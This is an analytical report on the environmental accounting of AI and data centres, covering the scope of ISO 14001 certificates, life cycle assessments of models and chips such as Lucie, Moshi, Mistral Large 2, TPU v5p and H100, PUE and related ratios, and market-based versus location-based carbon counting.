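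New capacity can also go uncovered for months. Google's energy certificate normally covers a building only after it has used 5 MW of electricity continuously for six months, unless the law requires an energy management system there. Amazon reports adding more than 1.2 GW of data-centre capacity in the last three months of 2025, ten times the capacity of the invented campus. If operators keep building at that pace, a noticeable share of their newest equipment could be running outside any certificate at a given time.

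A data centre's environmental management system usually covers chips and servers only as purchases, but the factories that make them may well have their own certificates. The electronics makers studied in *Greener standards, cleaner production?* had, on average, certified well over half of their sites, so AI hardware may come from factories that are more often certified than the data centres where it is used.

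A factory's certificate covers only that factory. Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC manufactures many of them, and SK Hynix supplies memory used with them. Even if all three companies held certificates for every site they own, each company's auditor would examine that company's use of energy, water and chemicals, and would have no reason to ask how many chips a data centre needed.

### Landlords and tenants

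The 2021 certificate for Equinix describes its activity as the management of "neutral co-location facilities" and associated services, which is essentially a landlord's work. An auditor would expect to see records for the chillers, backup generators, refrigerants and cooling water, all of which Equinix controls.

Equinix's average PUE in 2024 was 1.39, which implies that about 72% of the energy at its sites (1 ÷ 1.39) reached the computing equipment, or roughly 6,200 of the 8,560 GWh of electricity it used that year. Most of that equipment presumably belonged to customers. Equinix's certificate does not cover its customers' decisions about how many servers to install, which chips to put in them and how hard to run them.

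But a landlord can influence its tenants' use of electricity and water, even if it cannot control it. Equinix includes customers' equipment when it reports that renewable energy covers 96% of its electricity. It also gives customers figures on the electricity and water attributable to their own installations, and requests for its electricity report rose by nearly 50% in 2024. A landlord could also write efficiency terms into its leases, but it would risk losing tenants to a competitor with fewer conditions, which may be why providers tend to offer information instead.

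Cloud customers are in much the same position as tenants. AWS tells them that "Your organization is not automatically certified by association", though it adds that its certificate may make it easier for them to obtain their own. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers running demanding AI workloads on its infrastructure. If Anthropic trained a model in a certified AWS data centre, the certificate would cover how AWS ran the building, but not Anthropic's decisions about how large a model to train, how many experiments to run first, or how long the model should reason before answering. Those decisions largely determine how much computing the model needs. An auditor would examine them only if Anthropic had its own management system with model development in its scope.

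Responsibility can be divided among more than two companies. OneStop ESG describes how CoreWeave uses Stockholm campuses that belong to Conapto, a Swedish data-centre operator, where waste heat from the servers can go into the city's heating network. Conapto would be responsible for the building and the heat connection, CoreWeave for the chips, and CoreWeave's customers for what runs on them. A certificate for Conapto would give an outsider reason to think somebody manages the heat recovery properly, but it would not show whether CoreWeave had chosen efficient hardware or whether the customers' computing was worth the electricity.

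Companies can extend their own environmental management systems across these boundaries. Akamai, a content-delivery and cloud company, says its system, which is built around ISO 14001, covers data centres, offices and hardware, from initial strategy and architecture to the end of service. An AI developer could similarly include the computing it rents in its own system, although it would depend on its cloud provider for much of the data.

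### How buyers use certificates

Certificates have commercial value partly because buyers ask for them. They appeal to buyers because somebody else has already done the checking. A buyer running a tender can require ISO 14001 certification from bidders or award points for it, and each bidder then attaches a copy of its certificate. The European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement allows public bodies to ask for such certificates, as long as they accept equivalent ones.

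How much the buyer learns depends on how it words the question. Suppose a ministry is buying AI services and asks only whether each bidder holds an ISO 14001 certificate. Microsoft could truthfully answer yes and attach one that covers its devices business and two offices. The ministry would do better to ask for a certificate that names the building where its work will run, and then to check the following:

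- whether the company named on the certificate is the one signing the contract
- which activities the scope includes and excludes
- when the certificate expires
- whether it carries an accreditation body's mark

A contract with AWS would need to specify the region, because work that moved from Frankfurt to another region might fall outside the certificate's scope. For a company like CoreWeave that rents its buildings, the ministry would need to ask about both the landlord and the tenant. Even then, it would learn nothing about environmental performance unless it also asked for figures such as total electricity and water use.

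Certifiers' conditions give buyers some protection against exaggeration. EY CertifyPoint lets Google use its certificate in promotion only in ways that match the certificate's scope. A salesperson who implied that it covered Google's American data centres would break that condition. But EY CertifyPoint would have to notice the claim and object to its own client.

Data-centre operators also submit their certificates to regulators. Equinix included its Lloyd's Register certificate in an environmental permit application to England's Environment Agency, and Digital Realty filed its Crawley summary with another application. The summary is probably more useful to a regulator than the certificate, because it describes procedures, such as how staff report a serious fuel or oil spill and how the site trains them to use spill kits.

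The operators are also large buyers and make demands of their suppliers. Amazon audits suppliers against its own supply-chain standards and says it is working to apply them to AI hardware and services. Equinix tracks whether its suppliers have set science-based climate targets, and in 2024 those that had accounted for 29% of the Scope 3 emissions it counts for this purpose. Such requirements can apply to factories that no data centre's certificate covers. They can also produce little but paperwork, as King and colleagues found among suppliers to the car industry.

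### Whether scopes will widen

A defender of ISO 14001 could accept most of this and reply that a company has to start with part of its operations. Starting with a few sites is sensible, because staff can find out what works before the company applies it everywhere. Google went from two European sites to five in 14 months, and in that time stopped excluding server operations. OVHcloud has also widened its coverage in stages. Leaseweb calls its Dutch certificate part of a long-term global strategy, and Equinix says it pursues ISO certification for every site it builds or buys.

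This reply is reasonable, so a narrow scope in one year does not prove bad faith. But Google's expansion is less impressive given that its sites in Belgium, Finland and Ireland already had certificates in 2013. Only the Dutch and Danish sites extend ISO 14001 to countries that Google had not covered by then. Microsoft's scope has hardly changed since at least 2023, even as the company built AI data centres very quickly.

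A certificate can also list more sites while covering a smaller share of an operator's capacity. Suppose an operator has 2,000 MW, half of it within a certificate's scope. It adds 500 MW in Europe, where the law gives large energy users more reason to keep management systems, and 1,500 MW in the United States, but extends the certificate only to the new European capacity. The certificate now covers 1,500 MW instead of 1,000 MW, yet the covered share has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. None of the certificates in the table gives the capacity of the sites it names, so an outsider cannot work out the share for any of these companies.

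The gap in the United States has no technical cause. Google certified its American data centres in 2012, before any of its European ones, and ISO 14001 has the same requirements in both places. An operator could apply to have its newest American campuses audited and covered by its certificate once they were running.

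## Whether life cycle assessment can capture the footprint of an AI model

Life cycle assessment can estimate the emissions of an individual AI model, a figure that an ISO 14001 certificate for a data centre does not provide. Researchers with access to a supercomputer's electricity readings or a developer's training logs have used the method to produce credible carbon estimates for particular models. It works much less well from outside a company, and two published results are rarely comparable, even when both cite the ISO standards.

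ISO 14040 sets out the principles of life cycle assessment, and ISO 14044 gives the detailed requirements. They divide an assessment into four stages: goal and scope, inventory, impact assessment and interpretation. Both standards date from 2006 and apply to all products and services, so an analyst has to work out what each stage means for a language model.

### Goal and scope

The analyst first states the study's purpose, then chooses a functional unit and a system boundary to suit it. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a developer might use a family of trained models as the functional unit, while a customer might prefer a batch of answered queries.

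For companies that buy AI services, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes measuring emissions in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The unit is convenient because companies already count tokens to track costs, but it can mislead. For example, an ordinary model might answer a question in 400 tokens and emit 2 g per 1,000 tokens, while a reasoning model needs 4,000 tokens and emits 1 g per 1,000. The reasoning model emits half as much per token but five times as much per answer, 4 g compared with 0.8 g.

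The ordinary model's answer might also be wrong. A functional unit should describe a service at a stated level of performance, so 1,000 correct answers to a fixed set of questions would be a fairer unit than a million tokens. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) includes performance in its functional unit, which is the development and public release of a speech model that responds within 200 milliseconds.

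The system boundary lists the processes that the study counts. For a language model, an analyst has to decide whether to include:

- collecting, cleaning and storing the training data
- experiments, including failed runs and abandoned designs
- the final training run
- answering users after release
- making and disposing of the hardware, and constructing the building

ISO 14044 allows an analyst to omit minor processes but requires the analyst to state the rule for omitting them. Running a popular model after release is seldom a minor process. Fernandez and colleagues cite company reports that answering users takes about 60% of Google's AI power use and 70% of Meta's.

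### Inventory: 1,000 servers for 30 days

In the inventory stage, the analyst adds up the energy, materials and emissions that cross the boundary. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 servers, each drawing 10 kW around the clock for 30 days, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2. The electricity use is:

1,000 × 10 kW × 720 hours × 1.2 = 8.64 GWh

This causes about 3,460 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 400 g per kilowatt-hour, and about 260 tonnes on a grid that emits 30 g.

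The servers also have embodied emissions. If making each one emitted 1,300 kg, the 1,000 servers account for 1,300 tonnes, but they will do other work before and after this training run. The usual approach is to assign the run a share of those emissions equal to the fraction of the servers' working life it occupied. For a 30-day run and a working life of four years, or 1,460 days, the share is 1,300 × 30 ÷ 1,460, or about 27 tonnes. With a life of six years, it is about 18 tonnes.

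| | Grid at 400 g/kWh | Grid at 30 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3,456 tonnes | 259 tonnes |
| Servers, if they last four years | 27 tonnes (0.8% of total) | 27 tonnes (9% of total) |
| Servers, if they last six years | 18 tonnes (0.5% of total) | 18 tonnes (6% of total) |

The figure of 1,300 kg is on the low side. Eight of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors (GPUs), at 164 kg each, account for roughly that much without the computer that houses them. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) puts that host computer at another 1,400 kg. Adding that to each server would raise the four-year share to about 56 tonnes.

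The footprint also depends on how analysts divide the emissions of shared hardware. Under ISO 14044, analysts should avoid dividing up a shared process where they can, and otherwise prefer a physical measure over prices. Studies of AI models commonly use the GPU-hour, which is one GPU occupied for one hour. The calculation above assumes that the servers are never idle, but López-Rauhut and colleagues assume that hardware works 60% of the time and spread its manufacturing emissions over only those working hours. Their method raises the share in the example from 27 to about 45 tonnes.

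The example leaves out the building, cooling plant, networks, data storage, water and metals. Some of these omissions are large. Lucie's developers trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Making the equipment for the section they used emitted 2,169 tonnes: 748 for servers and chips, 612 for the cooling system, 541 for storage and 268 for the power supply. Cooling and power equipment lasts for decades, so its emissions are spread over more years, but servers and chips still make up less than half of the yearly figure.

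### Impact assessment and interpretation

An inventory can contain thousands of substances. In the impact assessment stage, the analyst converts them into a few kinds of environmental effect by multiplying each quantity by a standard factor. Jean Zay, for example, leaks 14 kg of a refrigerant each year. Each kilogram warms the climate as much as 1,430 kg of carbon dioxide, so the leak counts as 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Léobet and colleagues enter 15 tonnes, apparently by mistake.

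A carbon footprint covers only climate change. Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues (2026), in *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?*, point to the European Union's Environmental Footprint method, which has 16 categories, including water, land use, and minerals and metals. These are "midpoint" indicators, which measure pressure on the environment rather than the eventual harm. *BIRDS* (2026), a study of how running language models affects biodiversity, converts midpoint results for acidification, nutrient pollution and toxicity into an "endpoint", an estimate of species lost over time.

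An analyst who counts only carbon can miss trade-offs. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated the environmental impact that developing their model would have had in several countries. Development in Sweden or France would have caused low emissions but high water consumption, because hydropower and nuclear plants use a lot of water, while development in coal-heavy Poland would have caused high emissions but low water consumption. Similarly, electricity can cause nearly all of a model's carbon emissions while mines and chip factories cause most of its toxic pollution and metal use.

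In interpretation, the last stage, the analyst tests which inputs most affect the result and whether the data can support a conclusion. In the 1,000-server example, switching grids changes the total by about 3,200 tonnes, while extending the servers' life from four to six years changes it by 9 tonnes. The developer should therefore consider the site first. The servers' life would deserve more attention on the cleaner grid.

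To get from training to a figure per answer, the analyst needs one more number. The formula that Fernandez and colleagues use amounts to this:

Emissions per answer = electricity for that answer + its share of hardware + (experiments + training) ÷ all answers the model ever gives

The 3,483 tonnes from training on the dirtier grid add 3.5 g to each answer if the model gives 1 billion answers in its lifetime, but only 0.035 g if it gives 100 billion. Nobody knows the final count until the developer retires the model, and developers of leading models do not publish it. In the worked case in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on how many tokens the model is assumed to process in its lifetime.

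A figure of this kind is an average, but people often misread it as the effect of asking one more question. Corlay and colleagues give the example of email, where popular estimates of 4 to 50 g per message combined the fixed energy use of devices and networks with the far smaller effect of sending one extra email. Similarly, someone who skips a chatbot question saves some electricity, but the training emissions have already happened.

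### Lucie, Moshi and Mistral Large 2

With good access to data, life cycle assessment can estimate the emissions from training a model, as the Lucie study shows. Lucie 7B is an open-source, 7-billion-parameter language model from a French consortium. Léobet and colleagues had 273 days of electricity readings from the H100 GPU section of the Jean Zay supercomputer. They calculated that each GPU-hour there causes 36.7 g of emissions, including cooling, storage and a share of manufacturing. Lucie's training took 574,564 GPU-hours, so by this estimate it caused about 21 tonnes of emissions.

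Nearly half of the training footprint comes from manufacturing, because French electricity emits only about 22 g per kilowatt-hour. By the study's figures, the training used roughly 520 MWh. On a grid at 400 g, the total would have been about 220 tonnes, with manufacturing below 5%. The study also generously assumes that servers and chips stay in use for ten years, the last four of them on lighter work. If they lasted only four years, the total on French electricity would be about 27 tonnes.

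The study's water figure is less reliable. Léobet and colleagues attribute 76 cubic metres of cooling water to Lucie, which is 5% of what the whole site evaporates. But Lucie used 5% of the H100 section's computing time, and that section takes only 47% of the site's electricity. Allocating the water in proportion to electricity use gives Lucie about 36 cubic metres. Their total also leaves out the water consumed by power stations, which would have been around 450 cubic metres at the rate they quote for French electricity.

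The assessment by Léobet and colleagues covers the stages from data preparation to testing the trained model. It excludes the building, use after release, failed runs and earlier experiments. They planned to measure metal depletion but have not yet calculated it. They call their approach "consistent in spirit" with ISO 14040 and 14044, and state that they did not commission the outside critical review that ISO provides for.

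The best evidence of how much failed runs and experiments can add to a model's footprint comes from Moshi, a speech model that also has 7 billion parameters. Kyutai, the French laboratory that developed it, gave López-Rauhut and colleagues its records of 3,534 training runs. The whole project took about 3 million GPU-hours and 5 GWh of electricity, and the final training accounted for less than 4% of the computing. Failed runs took 10%. Safety analyses and ablation studies, which test the effect of individual design choices, took 11%, mostly after the final model was ready.

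López-Rauhut and colleagues put the Moshi project's footprint at 319 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 19,000 cubic metres of water. They also report depletion of minerals, metals and fossil resources equivalent to 8 kg of antimony, a scarce element that analysts use as the reference. Moshi's final training alone accounts for less than 13 tonnes of the carbon, which is below Lucie's footprint, but the whole project's footprint is 15 times Lucie's. Neither comparison is fair, because Lucie's figure leaves out any earlier experiments.

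Moshi is probably an extreme case, because its developers were a new team attempting something new. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite other projects in which the final training took a larger share: 31% for BLOOM, an open language model; about two thirds for one generation of the OLMo models; and 18% for a later one. In the 1,000-server example on the dirtier grid, a share of two thirds would imply about 5,200 tonnes for the whole project, and a share of 4% would imply about 87,000 tonnes. An outsider with complete data on the final run still could not tell which figure was closer.

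The Moshi study also has gaps. Kyutai had no electricity readings, so the researchers estimated consumption from computing time, assuming the GPUs ran at 95% of their rated power. They left out data storage, use after release, disposal, the water used in chip factories, and some machines that Kyutai rented elsewhere for three months. Their water figure is equivalent to nearly 4 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than four times the rate that Léobet and colleagues quote for electricity in the same country. This difference may come from different ways of counting the water that power stations consume, but it means the two studies' water results cannot be compared.

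Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers a much larger commercial model, Mistral Large 2. The model has 123 billion parameters, according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*. By January 2025, it had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and depleted resources equivalent to 660 kg of antimony. Mistral reports that a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, causes 1.14 g of emissions, consumes 45 millilitres of water and depletes resources equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony, not counting the user's device.

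The scope of the larger set of figures is unclear. Mistral introduces them as the footprint of training but adds that they apply "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* describes them as covering both training and 18 months of operation. The difference affects any estimate of the footprint per answer. If all 20,400 tonnes came from training, the model would have to give about 18 billion answers before the training share of each one fell to 1.14 g.

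Mistral claims that its study complies with ISO 14040 and 14044, a claim neither French research team makes for its own. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the study with support from ADEME, France's agency for ecological transition, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral calls the result a first approximation because no reliable inventory of GPU manufacturing existed and the team had to estimate it. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) calls for more openness from GPU suppliers, naming Nvidia. A study can follow the ISO method correctly and still rest on a weak estimate of the hardware. Mistral's summary also gives totals without the inventory behind them, so outsiders cannot check how much that estimate affects the results.

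### Google's and Nvidia's assessments

Google has better data on its own chips than any outsider could get. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assesses five versions of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs for its own data centres. The functional unit is one AI computer, including the host machine, over six years. The study uses confidential details such as die sizes and factory yields, and power readings from working data centres.

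One TPU v5p, a chip from 2023, has embodied emissions of 1,101 kg, including its share of the host machine and the building. Data centre construction accounts for a fifth of this. Operating the chip for six years adds 4,288 kg by the market-based method, which credits Google's clean-energy purchases, or 11,532 kg by the location-based method. Embodied emissions are therefore 20% of the market-based total and 9% of the location-based total.

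To compare fast chips with slow ones, Schneider and colleagues divide emissions by the number of calculations the chips actually performed. The TPU v5p emits 283 g per 10^18 calculations by the market-based method. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 calculations, so on these chips it would have emitted about 89 tonnes, or about 208 tonnes by the location-based method. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) updates the market-based rate to 265 g. It gives the result for GPT-3 as "83 million metric tons", but the multiplication comes to 83 tonnes.

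A calculation is a poor functional unit for most readers, because they don't measure their use of a chatbot in units of 10^18 calculations. It also treats all calculations as equal, although chips can do low-precision ones faster and with less energy than high-precision ones. Schneider and colleagues followed ISO 14040 and 14044 for the manufacturing stages. They counted only greenhouse gases and excluded racks, network equipment and separate storage.

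Google has also studied the use of its Gemini models, taking the median text prompt in the Gemini app as the unit. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the energy per prompt fell by more than an order of magnitude in a year. Google's study covers electricity, water and a share of the hardware, but not the research that produced the models. The median is also a poor guide to demanding work, because electricity use varies by more than two orders of magnitude between types of task. Fernandez and colleagues add that Google's and OpenAI's figures for a query are hard to compare, because it is unclear which kinds of query each company included.

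Nvidia, whose chips most other developers use, has started to fill the gap that Mistral and Carbone 4 complained about. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* covers a board of eight H100 GPUs from raw materials to final assembly. The engineering consultancy WSP did the assessment. Nvidia (2025) states that the assessment conforms to ISO 14067, the standard for product carbon footprints, and that a third party verified it. Nvidia also says that data from suppliers covers more than 90% of the board's weight. The assessment leaves out electricity use, water and metals, and stops before the board reaches a customer.

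Embodied emissions reported in the same unit are not necessarily comparable. Nvidia reports 0.66 g per 10^18 calculations for the H100 board, while Google reports 58 g for the TPU v5p, nearly 90 times as much. Part of the difference may be real, but much of it arises because Google includes the host machine and the building, and Nvidia does not.

The two companies also appear to count calculations differently. At 164 kg per GPU, Nvidia's rate implies that each GPU does about 2.5 × 10^23 calculations in its lifetime, which over six years would mean more than 1,300 trillion a second without stopping. Google counted the work its chips actually did, and by its figures a TPU v5p averages about 100 trillion a second, or 22% of its top speed. A buyer who took the two companies' numbers at face value would badly misjudge whose chips are cleaner to make.

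| Subject and source | What the boundary includes | Carbon dioxide equivalent | Other impacts covered | Relation to ISO standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie 7B (Léobet and colleagues) | Data preparation, final training, manufacturing | 21 tonnes | On-site water | Similar approach; no critical review |
| Moshi (López-Rauhut and colleagues) | Whole research project, manufacturing | 319 tonnes | Water, minerals, metals, fossil resources | Uses the method; no claim of conformity apparent |
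| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | Training, apparently 18 months of use, manufacturing | 20,400 tonnes | Water, minerals and metals | Claims compliance with ISO 14040 and 14044 |
| One TPU v5p (Schneider and colleagues) | Manufacturing, building, six years of operation | 5.4 tonnes market-based; 12.6 location-based | None | Followed ISO 14040 and 14044 for manufacturing |
| One H100 GPU (Nvidia) | Manufacturing only | 0.164 tonnes | None | Claims conformity with ISO 14067 |

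### Objections and proposed remedies

Companies keep so much of the data secret that outsiders have to estimate, and their estimates can be far off. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes how Google researchers, using the company's own data, calculated training emissions 88 times lower than an earlier outside estimate. Outsiders can also underestimate the footprint. They tend to overestimate the energy that each step takes, but they miss steps they don't know about, such as the 96% of Moshi's computing that took place outside the final training.

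Corlay and colleagues raise a deeper problem. Even if AI developers published everything, nobody could measure the impact of a finished chip by examining it, because the pollution happened earlier, in factories that make many products at once and rarely allow outsiders to install instruments. Analysts therefore combine models of each component, usually with no measurement to check the total against.

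Many of those models are old. For example, analysts have often estimated the footprint of flash memory from the area of the chip, which can be inaccurate now that manufacturers stack memory cells in layers. Léobet and colleagues had to scale up figures from 2020 for Jean Zay's storage. Changing the background database can significantly alter the results for a GPU, and databases can become unavailable. Corlay and colleagues report that NegaOctet, a French database behind several AI studies, is no longer on sale and that only part of it is public. Some of them were also presenting results from an online calculator for AI models when its developers updated it. The results changed significantly, and there was no way to go back to the old version.

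The third difficulty, and the easiest to fix, is that studies include different things in the footprint, so their results can't be compared. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, reviewed the tools for measuring AI's carbon footprint and found that some studies count only the GPU's electricity, while others include processors, memory, storage and cooling. Published estimates of water use differ by several orders of magnitude, which Fernandez and colleagues attribute partly to whether the analysts counted consumption at power stations.

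The remedies on offer match these problems fairly well:

- **Secret data.** *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes a standard table for providers to fill in, with electricity per token, the emissions of the local grid, data-centre overhead, and embodied and training emissions. Mistral suggests making two figures compulsory: the total for training and the impact of an additional answer.
- **Old or untraceable models.** Corlay and colleagues want an open repository that keeps every version of a model, states where it applies and links it to the measurements behind it. If somebody found an error in one component, software could then flag every result that depended on it.
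- **Incomparable boundaries.** Kim and colleagues call for a common measurement protocol, and Fernandez and colleagues want developers to meter processors, memory and networks as well as GPUs.

None of these would make the results exact. Léobet and colleagues mention an uncertainty of about 20% in the method they use for computing centres, not counting uncertainty about chip manufacturing. Such estimates are precise enough for some decisions. In the 1,000-server example, the choice of grid changes emissions more than tenfold, so no plausible error in the servers' footprint could reverse the conclusion. A customer choosing between two similar models from different companies needs much more precise figures than the assessments published so far provide.

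### ISO/IEC TR 20226 and other standards work

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), known as TR 20226, devotes a passage to life cycle assessment under ISO 14040 and 14044 but does not settle these questions. The 61-page document is a technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements, so a developer cannot conform to it or be certified against it. It is also outside the ISO 14000 series, because it comes from the AI subcommittee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), not from TC 207.

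The report's table of contents lists dozens of what the abstract calls "related potential metrics", from GPU energy, PUE and water use to the carbon intensity of a machine learning model. Some, such as light pollution and the disruption of ecosystems, would be unfamiliar to most AI developers. The report covers the supply chain from mines to abandoned devices, and its ways to reduce harm include certifying hardware and data centres. It is a useful checklist of what an assessment might leave out, but two developers could choose different metrics from it and publish figures that nobody could compare. A note in the abstract fairly describes the document as a help to other projects.

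Some of those projects were under way before it appeared. *AI and sustainability* (Ellens and Isaak, 2024) describes a joint advisory group set up by the AI and data-centre subcommittees to draw up a roadmap and recommend new standards. In June 2024, a technical specification on the ecodesign of digital services (TS 20125) was a working draft. Unlike TR 20226, it was to contain requirements as well as recommendations. The data-centre subcommittee already had a series of indicators, ISO/IEC 30134, that includes PUE and similar ratios for water and carbon. These describe a building, so an analyst would still have to divide the building's impact among the models that run in it. Software Carbon Intensity, a separate measure, is the rate of emissions per unit of software use.

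In 2024 France's standards body, AFNOR, published SPEC 2314, a reference document for "frugal AI". It divides the life of an AI system into seven phases, from data to disposal, and sets out which environmental indicators to report. The Lucie and Mistral studies both followed it, but they differ on whether to count use after release and whether to calculate the depletion of metals, so sharing a framework has not made them comparable.

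Other industries deal with this through product category rules, which set the functional unit, the boundary and other choices for one type of product. Corlay and colleagues report that technical committees are drafting such rules for carbon and wider environmental footprints, and expect the European Commission to require footprints for computing and communications products. Rules for language models would have to specify, among other things, how long hardware is assumed to last, whose footprint includes idle machines, and how much of the footprint of a developer's earlier research counts toward the model it releases.

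## Whether efficiency gains count when total use grows

Efficiency is a rate, such as the energy a data centre uses for each unit of computing. Emissions and water use are totals, which depend on both the rate and the amount of computing. If computing grows faster than the rate falls, an operator can report better efficiency every year while using more electricity and water.

Suppose an operator cuts its PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 while its computing load rises from 100 to 300 MW.

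| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overhead per MW of computing | 0.4 MW | 0.2 MW |
| Total overhead | 40 MW | 60 MW |
| Total power | 140 MW | 360 MW |

The overhead for each megawatt of computing has halved, but total overhead has grown by 50% and total power by 157%. To stay at 140 MW with the better PUE, the operator would have had to limit computing to about 117 MW.

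The efficiency gain still saves 60 MW, because the expanded site would draw 420 MW at the old PUE. Whether the expansion raises electricity use overall depends on where the extra computing came from. Amazon puts the average PUE of companies' own data centres at 1.63. If all 200 MW of new load had moved from data centres like those, it would have drawn 326 MW there, and the move would have cut the combined total from 466 to 360 MW. About two thirds of the new load would have to come from such data centres to keep total electricity use from rising.

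Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although the computing they did had grown more than sixfold. This was partly because companies moved work from inefficient server rooms to the cloud. AI operators have less scope to repeat this, because training a large language model mostly does not replace work already being done in old server rooms.

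### Whether this is continual improvement under ISO 14001

The operator in the example would almost certainly satisfy ISO 14001, just as the invented campus could meet its PUE objective while using nearly 50% more electricity. The standard's definitions of continual improvement and environmental performance do not refer to total electricity use.

An auditor could still object if the operator promised lower total emissions in its environmental policy but set objectives that did not reflect that promise. Total emissions therefore matter to the audit mainly when the company has chosen to commit to lowering them.

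Companies can reconsider such promises. In 2020, Meta set a goal of reaching net-zero emissions across its value chain by 2030. Clancy (2026) reports in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* that two executives now say the company is "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones" because AI has grown faster than they expected and clean power has grown more slowly. Amazon has kept its long-term pledge but set a new 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its electricity, which is a rate. ISO 14001 would not have prevented either change.

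### PUE and the other ISO/IEC 30134 measures

Nearly all the indicators in the ISO/IEC 30134 series, which includes PUE, are ratios. These five are the most relevant to energy, carbon and water.

| Measure | Calculation | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy ÷ computing energy | Lower |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy to which the operator holds the rights ÷ total energy | Higher |
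| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Energy reused outside the data centre, such as heat for homes ÷ total energy | Higher |
| Carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) | Carbon dioxide emissions ÷ computing energy | Lower |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Water used ÷ computing energy | Lower |

Other parts of the series cover cooling equipment and how efficient and busy the servers are. Operators publish the server measures much less often than PUE, although servers use most of the electricity.

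PUE treats all energy that reaches the computing equipment as useful, even if the servers are idle. Suppose a site with 100 MW of computing and 20 MW of overhead switches off idle servers that draw 20 MW, and its overhead falls by only 2 MW. Total power drops from 120 to 98 MW, but PUE worsens from 1.20 to about 1.23. An operator can also improve its PUE without saving any energy by moving cooling work from the building's fans to fans inside the servers, whose electricity counts as computing energy.

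PUE also doesn't account for the power source. For a site that takes all its energy from the grid, CUE is roughly PUE multiplied by the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. A building with a PUE of 1.4 on a grid that emits 30 g per kilowatt-hour causes 42 g of emissions for each kilowatt-hour of computing. A building with a PUE of 1.1 on a grid that emits 400 g causes 440 g, more than ten times as much.

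The water measure has a similar gap, because operators usually report only the water used on site, not the water consumed by the power stations that supply them. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives both quantities for 2024. Its facilities consumed 3,123 million litres, while generating their electricity consumed an estimated 72,207 million litres, 23 times as much. Meta then subtracts most of the larger figure on the grounds that it buys wind and solar power, which need little water.

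Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, reports that Meta is the only large technology company to disclose the water consumed in generating its electricity. The estimate of that water rose by 37% in 2025, not counting the effect of Meta's clean-energy purchases. Meta's direct water consumption fell by 4% that year but rose by 24% in regions under high water stress. A company-wide figure for water usage effectiveness (WUE) would not show this regional increase, which matters most to the people who share the water.

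Meta's PUE stayed at 1.08 from 2022 to 2024, while its data centres' electricity use grew by 62%, from 11.2 to 18.1 TWh. If that PUE applied to all of them, eliminating all overhead would have saved about 1.3 TWh in 2024, a year in which their electricity use grew by 3.1 TWh.

### Software Carbon Intensity

ISO/IEC 21031 sets out a rate for software instead of buildings. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, developed the measure, called Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), and ISO and the IEC published it as a standard in 2024. The formula is:

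SCI = (E × I + M) per R

E is the electricity the software uses, I is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of that electricity, M is a share of the hardware's embodied emissions, and R is a functional unit such as one request. If a service uses 0.3 kWh to answer 1,000 requests on a grid that emits 400 g per kilowatt-hour, its electricity causes 120 g of emissions. Adding 20 g for the hardware gives 140 g, or 0.14 g per request.

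The formula uses the emissions of the grid where the software runs, so a company cannot lower its score by buying renewable energy certificates or carbon offsets. It has to use less electricity, run the software somewhere cleaner or at a cleaner time, or get more work out of its hardware. This makes SCI harder to improve on paper alone than many corporate carbon figures. But SCI is still a rate, so total emissions can rise while the score falls. If the company halved its score to 0.07 g per request and then answered 3,000 requests instead of 1,000, its emissions would rise from 140 to 210 g.

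The Green Software Foundation added an extension for AI in 2025. It gives the provider a score for building the model, including data preparation and training, and the consumer a separate score for running it. Each score has its own functional unit, for example a token for running a language model. The split prevents a developer from presenting a low figure per answer as the footprint of the whole system. A buyer still needs the provider's data to calculate either score properly, but the extension does not require anyone to publish that data.

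### Two ways of counting the same electricity

The invented campus with a PUE of 1.2 uses about 1,051 GWh of electricity a year. On a grid that emits 400 g of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 420,000 tonnes by the location-based method. The company can then buy energy attribute certificates, each of which lets it claim one megawatt-hour of, for example, wind power. If it buys 1,051,000 of them from the same market, it can report zero emissions by the market-based method. At an assumed price of $3 each, the certificates would cost about $3.2 million, or 3% of the campus's electricity bill.

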